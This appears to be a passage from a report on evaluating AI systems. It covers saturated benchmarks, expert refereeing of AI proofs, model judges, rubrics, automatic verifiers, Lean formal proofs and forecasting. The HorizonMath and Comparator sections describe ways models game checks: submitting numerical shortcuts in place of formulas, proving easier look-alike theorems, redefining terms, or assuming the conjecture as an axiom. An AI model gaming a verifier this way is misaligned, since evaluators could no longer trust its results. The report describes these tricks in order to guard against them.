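People who are relaxed about saturation argue that human comparisons remain useful if they involve the right things, such as cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model achieve the same improvement. The model is the better choice below that budget and the person above it. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls that figure very uncertain. The six models tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300.

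A model can also score high without being reliable. When Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's scale, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room on the scale at 80% and even more at 95%. An employer may need a success rate far above 50%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard expected of an employee.

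Burnham also thinks a saturated benchmark is useful, even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it shows that they can do that kind of task. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests setting targets well above human ability, for example with problems that nobody has solved. In optimisation tasks, such as making a numerical program run faster, the human result need not be the upper limit. A program three times as fast as the human version is better than one twice as fast, and no expert has to judge that.

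METR is more concerned about losing the ability to measure models. In February 2026, a month after expanding its collection of tasks, it reported that models had nearly saturated the collection. The worry is greatest for safety decisions, where a developer can use a low score, but not one near the maximum, as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. Anthropic had used tests to rule out a higher risk level for its earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of them. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said no.

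The two sides are partly answering different questions. A saturated benchmark is good evidence that a model can do the tasks in it, so Burnham is right that it still has some value. But it provides almost no evidence about what the model can't do, and to learn that, developers have to keep building benchmarks that models haven't saturated. Adamczewski suspects that new benchmarks will remain worth their rising cost, because knowing what AI can and can't do matters more as it gets more powerful. AI also speeds up building them now. But money doesn't remove all the delays, and models had solved many of MirrorCode's tasks before its developers released it.

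Stricter reliability targets would leave models more room to improve on existing tasks, as Marcus suggests, but they require an answer key with fewer errors. METR's January note on limitations estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model could succeed on only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

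## Who can grade an answer when there is no key?

Some responses can't be graded against a reference answer. A theorem can have several valid proofs, so a grader can't reject one just because it differs from the question writer's proof. A question may ask for a statistic that nobody has calculated, and a research plan has no correct version. In these cases, a person or a model has to judge the response itself.

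### Thirty mathematicians and 39 proofs

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research whose proofs they have not yet published. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten such problems for anyone to try. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, noted that for now only a human expert could assess the solutions. There was no formal grading, and according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's Second Batch of Math Problems Test AI*, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check.

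The organisers therefore recruited referees for the second round, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reported in June. They chose ten new problems that had human proofs of at most eight pages and that several leading models had failed to solve within 30 minutes. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses from academic teams (a harness is software that calls a model many times and checks its work). The four systems had 24 hours and produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical fault.

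Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and gave it one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An error called for only minor revisions if the specialists would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

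Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade (flawless or minor revisions). The best grade on two others was major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

The referees also found faults that a comparison of final answers would miss. One rejected solution depended on a lemma that they disproved with a counterexample, and the lemma apparently didn't appear in the papers cited for it. In general, the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones too briefly. Three correct solutions to another problem closely followed a published paper by the problem's author, and two of them didn't cite it.

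Experts reading the same proof don't always reach the same verdict. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test for automatic graders built from expert referees' reports. The test excludes one system, whose proofs were full of errors, and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed. That left 16 of 29 proofs, assuming the excluded system had submitted all ten solutions. Some of the disagreements were probably slight. On one solution, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other asked for minor revisions to the wording.

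### Repeating the exercise for each new model

An answer key is expensive to write, but it can be reused to grade any number of models. Referees' reports on one model's proofs are of little use for grading the next model, whose proofs will be different. The second round needed between 78 and 117 reports. If each of the thirty referees worked two eight-hour days at an assumed $100 an hour, their time would be worth $48,000, or about $1,200 per solution. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on all ten problems cost $117.

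First Proof can't easily reuse its problems, because it publishes the human proofs, the AI solutions and the reports after each round, and a later model may have been trained on them. Each round therefore needs new problems as well as new reports. Some second-round problems took their contributors a few hours to solve, and one took two people four to five months.

The organisers managed to hold a third round within four months. In October, thirty reviewers met to grade five systems on ten new problems. First Proof (2026) reports that the ProofCouncil harness solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, and that every problem was solved by at least one system. Both scores were two higher than in June, although part of that gain could come from an easier problem set. Running GPT-6 Astra cost $36. The next round is planned for January 2027, and OpenAI has already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

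Wrong proofs now lose marks, which encourages a system to submit nothing when it is unsure and spares the referees some reading. Anthropic's entry, Siege, held back five of its ten solutions, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). To get a result without waiting for referees, the paper's researchers ran their own system on the October problems and had a language model compare its results with the published ones. They state that these grades are based only on comparing the statements, not on reviewing the proofs.

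### A model judge without the answer

Language models are an obvious substitute for the referees because they can grade thousands of responses quickly. A model judge that has the reference answer only has to recognise the same answer in different words. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) measures how model judges perform without the reference answer.

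One study used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median performance of a certain kind of cell is or how many papers meet a condition. A program calculated the correct answers from records of 45,441 devices. Six systems, all built on the same small open model, produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then graded every response under three conditions: with the correct answer, with the material that the system had retrieved, and with only the question and the response.

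The plain rate of agreement with the correct verdicts would be misleading here. Because so few responses were correct, a judge that rejected everything would agree with the correct verdicts 79.6% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge accepted the same number of responses at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, so the judge that rejects everything scores 0.

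Given only the question and the response, Opus 5.5 accepted 23.0% of the responses and agreed with the correct verdicts on 84.9%. A random judge with the same acceptance rate would agree on 0.204 × 0.230 + 0.796 × 0.770, or 66.0%. Kappa is therefore (84.9 − 66.0)/(100 − 66.0), or about 0.56 (the published value is 0.557). When the judge had the correct answer, kappa was 0.982.

The retrieved material raised kappa only slightly, to 0.576. A judge can't confirm a median over hundreds of papers from eight passages.

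The judge, Opus 5.5, did worst on the most accurate system, which could query the device database and was right 52.6% of the time. Without the correct answers, the judge accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong responses and put its accuracy at 66.4%, so a third of the responses it accepted were wrong. It accepted 6% to 11% of the wrong responses from systems that only searched text. A specific number from a database apparently looks convincing even when the query was wrong.

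When the judge could also see the queries and their results, it caught some mistakes, such as a query that calculated a mean instead of a median. It still accepted 26.0% of the wrong responses. Its estimate of the system's accuracy, 52.2%, was almost exactly correct, but only because it also rejected 24.2% of the correct responses. An evaluator who checked only the overall score would have thought the judge was reliable.

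Smaller judges couldn't even rank the systems correctly. Without the correct answers, the open model Qwen3-14B ranked the system with no access to the literature first, though that system was the worst of the six and was right only 4.2% of the time.

The study covers one field, and a single small model wrote all the responses. The judge did not have the full set of device records in any condition. A judge that could run its own queries would redo the work, as a second expert does, and might be considerably more accurate.

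### Models as graders of proofs

A proof contains everything the grader needs to check, apart from the results it cites, so a model judge might manage better without a reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, using 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They inserted errors into correct solutions that should lower the score by a certain number of points out of seven. Two experts then graded each solution.

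The experts' agreement with each other was 0.76, measured by a version of kappa that penalises a two-point difference four times as much as a one-point difference. They gave the same grade to 58% of the solutions, and their grades were within one point of each other on 85%.

Models given a reference solution and a marking scheme stayed below 0.70. Without either, the best model reached 0.53, because a judge must then first work out how the problem can be solved. Some smaller models did better without the reference solution, because when they were given it, they couldn't follow it and made things up.

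The differences between individual models are uncertain because there are only 48 solutions to six problems. The inserted errors may also be harder to notice than the ones models make themselves, because the rest of each solution is correct.

Evidence from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad is more encouraging. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two automatic graders each gave an AI system's entry about 32 points out of 42, and the official result was 30. But a total can be nearly right while the grades for individual problems are wrong, as in the solar-cell study. One of the graders had also guided the search for proofs, and a search that keeps the proofs a grader scores highest tends to find ones that the grader overrates.

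### Correcting a judge with a few expert marks

Evaluators can also combine the two kinds of grader, using a small number of expert marks to measure the model judge's error. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) worked out how much expert time this can save.

Suppose a model judge grades 10,000 responses and accepts 80% of them. Experts then grade a random 100 of them and accept 90, where the judge had accepted 81. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about nine points too low, and the corrected estimate is 80% + 9 points = 89%. On average, this correction removes the judge's bias however poor the judge is, if the experts' sample is random.

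The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 100 responses, and having the judge grade another million would hardly reduce that uncertainty. The best method therefore weights the judge's verdicts according to how strongly they correlate with the experts' marks. If that correlation is ρ, and the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many expert marks as they would without a judge.

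Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this if it uses only the two sets of marks. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's responses, so such a judge can reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most half.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 responses correctly. The evaluator has 100 failures to count, but the judge also makes 100 mistakes. Even if the judge catches every failure and its only mistakes are rejecting correct responses, it rejects 200 responses, half of which are correct.

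The table shows how many expert marks an evaluator needs to estimate this model's accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Judge | Correct responses rejected (of 900) | Wrong responses accepted (of 100) | Expert marks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No judge | – | – | 860 |
| 90% agreement, always too harsh | 100 | 0 | 480 |
| 90% agreement, errors split evenly | 50 | 50 | 690 |
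| 90% agreement, accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 860 |
| 99% agreement | 5 | 5 | 90 |

Three of these judges have the same rate of agreement, but one saves nearly half of the expert marks and another saves none. The last judge's verdicts are correct more often than the model's responses, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

Applying the formula to the published error rates in the solar-cell study suggests that Opus 5.5's verdicts would save about 31% of the expert marks when it lacked the correct answers and about 97% when it had them. The limit of one half doesn't apply there either, because the systems were right much less often than the judge.

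Without correction, even an accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90% of responses, its estimate of a model's accuracy can be up to ten points too high or too low, and the error can differ from model to model. In the worst case, an evaluator can therefore trust the order of two models only if their scores differ by more than 20 points, while leading models often differ by two or three.

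In experiments on MMLU and a set of conversations, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when one of the best models available judged much weaker ones. The limit therefore matters most for a newly released model that is better than every available judge. The exception is a task where judging a response is much easier than producing it, since a judge can then be more accurate than the model it grades.

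Halving the number of expert marks still saves a lot of work when each mark takes as much effort as a referee's report. But the method needs enough responses to estimate the judge's errors, and First Proof has only ten problems per round.

### When the experts disagree

So far, the experts have been judging something that is either correct or not. But nobody can be sure whether a research proposal is promising or misguided before doing the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher prefers.

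Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, from 1 to 5. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among the revised scores they were strongly confident in. The final benchmark uses only those scores, and only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree 77% of the time.

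Most of the models tested scored no better than chance. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 60% at maximum reasoning effort but only 48% at low effort. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed could come close to 60%.

The highest score a model could reach is also unclear, because each reference answer is one researcher's preference. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers judge independently, 77% agreement means that each researcher picks the better proposal about 87% of the time, so a model with perfect judgement would score about 87%. The same reasoning gave a limit of 82% for GDPval. But researchers may disagree because they value different things, and then there is no better proposal for a model to identify.

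The researchers may also agree for poor reasons. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The benchmark does test whether models could stand in for a researcher's feedback, as Baig and colleagues say, but it can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

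### What rubrics add

A rubric divides one broad judgement into smaller ones, which makes it easier for graders to agree and shows where a response falls short. In First Proof's third round, the referees scored correctness, exposition and the crediting of earlier work separately (*Third Batch*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its solutions.

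Rubrics also help model judges somewhat. Most of the models in the *TASTE* experiments did better with the researchers' rubric than without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that a marking scheme and a reference solution together raised average agreement with experts by 0.06.

However, a judge may not follow the rubric. The *TASTE* rubric tells graders not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. The model judges saw this instruction, but when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive 42% of the judges' decisions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the judges' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 pairs.

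Rubric criteria can be general or specific. A general criterion, such as "The proof is correct", fits any valid proof, but the grader needs the expertise to decide whether a proof meets it. A specific criterion, such as "The proof uses the following lemma", is much easier to check, but it works only if good solutions resemble the rubric author's own.

One problem from the second round of First Proof shows what can go wrong with specific criteria. Some weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the kept weights have a probability of at least p of adding up to at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect this with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sums of numbers. A partial solution of that conjecture then showed that the inequality holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

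ProofCouncil missed this connection. It instead proved the inequality when p is 1/n for any whole number n, and when p is 2/n for any whole number n of at least 6. It also showed that the inequality can fail for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and the 2/n result apparently new, and they asked only for minor revisions.

If the contributors had written a rubric from their own solution, with four points for making the connection and three for using the partial result, ProofCouncil would have scored zero out of seven. They could have added a criterion for "any other valid argument", but a grader would then have needed enough expertise to recognise one, and the rubric was supposed to reduce that need.

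A specific rubric can also award too much credit. Another system's solution to the same problem relied on the lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. If the rubric had given points for reducing the problem to a suitable lemma, a grader who didn't test the lemma might have awarded them.

For olympiad problems, organisers can write the marking scheme from a known solution and use contestants' past attempts to see which other approaches to expect. A new theorem has no known solution or past attempts to work from, and Ospanov and colleagues call writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution an open problem. HealthBench has the same limit because physicians wrote its rubrics. A reply that warned of a danger none of those physicians had thought of would earn no points for the warning.

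## Can an answer be checked without being known in advance?

First Proof needed thirty referees because someone has to read a proof to check it. Other solutions are much easier to check. Finding two numbers whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them to confirm the answer. A task has a generator-verifier gap when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. An evaluator can then write a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed solution meets the stated conditions. The verifier contains no solution, so it can also grade answers to problems that nobody has solved.

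### A grid of plus and minus ones

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of the numbers +1 and −1 in which every two rows are orthogonal: multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. The number of rows is the matrix's order. This one has order 4:

| Row | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | +1, +1, +1, +1 |
| 2 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| 3 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 4 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |

For rows 2 and 3, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero. The other five pairs of rows also give zero, so the matrix passes.

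At order 4, finding a solution is almost as easy as checking one. Of the 65,536 ways to fill the grid, 768 are Hadamard matrices, so random guessing succeeds about once in 85 attempts. At larger orders, random guessing is hopeless. Mathematicians conjecture that a Hadamard matrix exists for every order divisible by 4, but *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) reports that for about twenty years nobody could find one of order 668. A program can check a candidate of that order by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes about 149 million multiplications and is quick on an ordinary computer. Finding one is much harder, because even somebody who had guessed the right overall pattern would still have to choose 664 signs, which leaves about 10²⁰⁰ possibilities.

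On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and two collaborators, working with Claude, announced Hadamard matrices for order 668 and the eleven other missing orders below 2,000. The announcement contained the matrices but no explanation of how the team found them. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes checking the one of order 668 on a phone with about 20 lines of code. Egan and colleagues verified all twelve and then had to work backwards to describe their structure. The smallest order with no known matrix is now 2,396.

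This kind of check can confirm a correct answer but can't show that none exists. For example, there is no Hadamard matrix of order 3, because three products of +1 or −1 always add up to an odd number and so never to zero. A verifier would reject every attempt at order 3 without indicating that the task is impossible. Showing that it is impossible requires an argument, which the verifier can't check.

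Judging an ordinary written solution may also be easier for models than producing one, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, reports that when three models checked their own work, each consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right. However, if 70% of the steps are correct, a judge that approves every step also judges 70% of them correctly. The result therefore shows that the models did better than they would have by approving everything, but not that their approval can be trusted.

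### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI uses verifiers for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which is separate from the FrontierMath tiers. The collection began in January 2026 with 14 unsolved problems and had 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians propose problems from their own fields, and an editorial board of three mathematicians judges whether a solution would interest others. The contributor then writes the verifier, which must run on a typical laptop in under an hour. The contributor's pay depends mostly on how complex the verifier is.

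Some verifiers check a single object, such as a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M23. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the model must submit an algorithm, which the verifier runs on a challenge set of numbers for which nobody knows a construction. According to Epoch AI, these numbers are so large that searching case by case would be hopeless. Success on all of them is strong evidence of a general method, though the algorithm could still fail on a number outside the set.

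According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, staff test the verifiers on solved variants of the problems. For the Hadamard problem, a natural variant would be order 428, which mathematicians solved before they turned to 668. A verifier that passes may still reject a correct solution that differs from the known one, just as tests in the coding benchmarks may accept the human fix but reject a different correct one. In July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One of them, which had been in the benchmark's top category, "Breakthrough", was to write an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be untied by passing the string through itself once.

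Epoch AI removed three more problems for other reasons. In March, it decided that no solution to one of them would be worth publishing. In July, it removed a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, because the problem was not notable enough. In September, it removed a problem that required finding a counterexample, because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier to check.

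More of the remaining problems may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% have no solution that a verifier could confirm, because the object either doesn't exist or is too large. With 50 problems, that would be 5 to 20.

A problem counts as solved once the verifier has accepted a solution and a mathematician has confirmed it. Epoch AI then retires the problem, because later models could look up the answer. The benchmark therefore records which problems have been solved and by whom, instead of giving each model a percentage score.

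Deciding who solved a problem has proved difficult. In August 2026, researchers working with AI solved the M23 problem. Epoch AI credited the humans because its rule for crediting AI required the core ideas to come unambiguously from AI, and the group could not clearly separate its own ideas from the model's. A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the matrix of order 668, pending a fuller account from the team. In September, it added a third label, "human + AI", for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously, and applied it to several problems. Epoch AI suggests that anyone who needs a two-way split count these as AI solutions, which is a more generous rule than the one it used for M23.

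The number of problems solved by AI therefore depends on the rule for counting them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first in March, and Epoch AI had recently announced the second when The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* appeared in the summer. The Hadamard matrix brings the total to at least three, before counting any joint solutions. But the first was the hypergraph problem, which Epoch AI later removed as not notable enough. Two people had also guided GPT-5.4 Pro on that problem with a prompting method they had developed on similar ones, according to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026).

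### HorizonMath

HorizonMath has 113 problems, and its verifiers are public, unlike Epoch AI's. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents gathered candidate problems from the research literature and experts narrowed them down. Ten of the problems already have solutions and are used for calibration.

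The benchmark uses three kinds of check. For some problems, the verifier confirms that an object has all the required properties, as with a Hadamard matrix. For others, a solution must beat the best published result. Most of the problems, however, are to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can so far only calculate approximately. One of these numbers, from a calculation in physics, is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

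Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The verifier calculates such a formula to many digits and compares it with a reference value, normally to 20 digits. This formula matched to 140.

Even a very close match does not prove that a formula is exact. The number e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree to far more than 20 significant digits, but they are not equal. Wang and colleagues therefore treat an accepted formula as a strong conjecture until somebody proves it.

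A greater danger is that a model calculates the number instead of explaining it. It could copy out a long decimal or submit a program that evaluates the original integral, and either would match the reference value. Wang and colleagues therefore show models no more than five significant figures and use a language model to reject submissions that contain forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding agent Codex, solved 10 of 113 problems. Another 50 of its answers matched numerically but failed the shortcut check, so its score could have been 60 without it. The language model that does the checking may also miss an unusual loophole or reject a legitimate formula.

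GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum effort setting, had the best result. It solved 13 problems (11.5%) according to the main results, although the figure in the paper's efficiency analysis is 15. Seven of the 13 were calibration problems, so it solved only six of the 103 unsolved ones, or about 6%. GPT-5.4 Pro had already found solutions to three of those six. Specialists verified all six, which gives more assurance than the numerical check alone.

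### How Lean checks a proof

Most unsolved problems don't call for an object that a program can check. In his commentary for Epoch AI, editorial board member Dan Romik gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example. A counterexample to it would fit this format, but a proof would not.

Formal proof gets around this limit. Lean is a language in which mathematicians can write both statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. A very short example is

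`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that a + b equals b + a for any two natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Lean's library. A proof of a research result can run to many thousands of lines, but a small program called the kernel checks it by the same fixed rules as this one. The check doesn't depend on how a model came up with the proof or whether any person could follow it.

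An evaluator still has to guard against cheating. A submission could prove an easier theorem that looks like the required one, or redefine "prime" so that a claim about primes becomes trivial. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark uses Comparator, a program written by the organisation that develops Lean. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, the evaluator gives Comparator a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator accepts a submission only if the statement and every definition behind it are identical to that copy, and it rechecks the whole proof with the kernel, in isolation from the model's own computer.

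Comparator also checks which axioms, or assumptions accepted without proof, the proof uses. Without this check, a model could assume the conjecture as an axiom. Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, they state that two claims are equal if each implies the other, that equivalent things become equal when they are grouped together, and that one can always choose an element from a nonempty collection. Comparator also rejects any proof that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for steps that an author hasn't proved yet, because `sorry` adds another axiom.

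A bug in the kernel, Comparator or the isolation could still let a false proof through. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that Lean has bugs but expects them to produce false acceptances extremely rarely.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone writes (n − 1) + 1 = n in Lean, with n a natural number, to express that subtracting 1 from a number and adding it back gives the same number. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and have no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n = 0, the left side therefore equals 1, and the equation is false. A model could formally disprove the statement, and Lean would be right to accept the disproof, even though the claim the person meant to write is true.

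The wording of a real conjecture can be subtly ambiguous. Problem 741 in an online catalogue of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős involves the density of a set, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that it contains in the long run. That share may never settle on a single value, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent in an earlier project disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density. The version with lower density is still open. All three are reasonable readings of the original question, and a proof checker cannot determine which one Erdős meant.

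The same project attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, it unambiguously settled only four of the seven. For the others, the formal statement covered a part or a variant of the problem, or depended on how one read the problem.

Fifty of the 68 formal statements in FrontierMath Erdős come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, reviewed them all. When the benchmark was released, Epoch AI warned that these 18 might still contain errors and was looking for more experts to check them.

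### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom chose the 68 conjectures from 652 problems in his catalogue that were open in August 2026. He wanted the most interesting and difficult ones, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model can succeed by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. The only impossible tasks would be conjectures that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

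Conjecture 1 on the list shows how much more this format can cover. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest member of such a set with n members must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Refuting this requires a proof that every fraction fails for some set, because any single set leaves smaller fractions possible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found such a proof.

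That success did not count towards the model's score because it cost too much. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 of computing and 72 hours. In the first results, published in September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), for $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. OpenAI had not yet published a price for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high, and allowed GPT-6 Astra to spend more than intended. The model disproved conjecture 1 for $405, and Epoch AI excluded that result once it knew the true price.

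At 3% and $300 per attempt, a solution costs about $10,000 on average. Epoch AI also made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, and GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
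| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. The results for conjectures 548 and 571 suggest that a single failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed, so a few more attempts at this scale would probably not have changed the results much.

A low score may also reflect the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model disproved another famous conjecture of Erdős, about points in the plane that are exactly one unit apart, the ordinary proof was 18 pages long. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't yet contain. A model with a $300 budget might find such a proof but fail because it couldn't write it in Lean within that budget.

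Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, less than three months after Bloom chose them. This figure covers solutions by anyone, with any budget, so it isn't comparable with the 3%. Many of the solutions came on 6 October, when OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model.

That release also shows how much work formal checking can save. OpenAI's agents solved 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems they were given. Only 127 of the solutions came with a formal proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Mathematicians have to read the others, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, all from the group without formal (Lean) proofs. Formal proofs should prevent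 most such withdrawals, but three cases are too few to confirm it. About two thirds of the solved problems had no formal proof, so three random withdrawals would all come from that group nearly 30% of the time.

### What people still have to decide

Different mathematicians would choose different problems, and Bloom calls his own selection very personal. Seven of the 68 conjectures are about Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different. He thinks one new insight could settle all seven, though this would be surprising, and a model's score could then rise by about ten percentage points.

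People also have to judge how important a solution is, often after seeing it. Several of Epoch AI's open problems require beating an existing record. Daniel Litt, another member of the editorial board, points out that people can tell whether the model had a new idea or just used more computing power only by looking at the solution. A model may also have found an old result that the specialists had overlooked. Epoch AI listed both possibilities before any model had solved a problem, so that nobody could accuse it of changing its standards afterwards.

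GPT-6 Astra disproved conjecture 74 six times, and Lean accepted all six disproofs. Adamczewski and Bloom had to read them to tell that they seemed to contain three different arguments. Lean had also confirmed the disproof of conjecture 1, but Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. This made the result easier for other mathematicians to understand and use.

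Some mathematicians think that using open problems as tests damages their field. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 28 Fields Medal winners published an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of research without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. Automatic checking makes this outcome more likely, because a company can confirm that a result is correct before any specialist has learned anything from it.

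### Letting the world decide

Outside mathematics, a later event can settle whether an answer was right. One question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was how many problems solved by AI the official FrontierMath Open Problems index would show on 1 May 2026. The 118 forecasters together gave a probability of 62.6% to one or fewer, 29.3% to exactly two and 8.1% to more than two. The correct answer was one or fewer.

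A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Here it is

(1 − 0.626)² + 0.293² + 0.081² = 0.23,

where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Somebody who had given one or fewer a probability of 95% would have scored better, but might still have been overconfident. One outcome can't show whether 62.6% was the right probability. Even with 100 separate forecasts of that kind, chance alone could move the number that come true by about nine either way.

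The main drawback is the delay. The benchmark had existed only since January, so this question took at most about four months to settle, but a model that makes a forecast about 2030 will have been replaced by the time anyone can check it. The outcome in this case also depended on human judgement, because Epoch AI decides which solutions to credit to AI, so forecasters had to predict its decisions as well as progress in mathematics.

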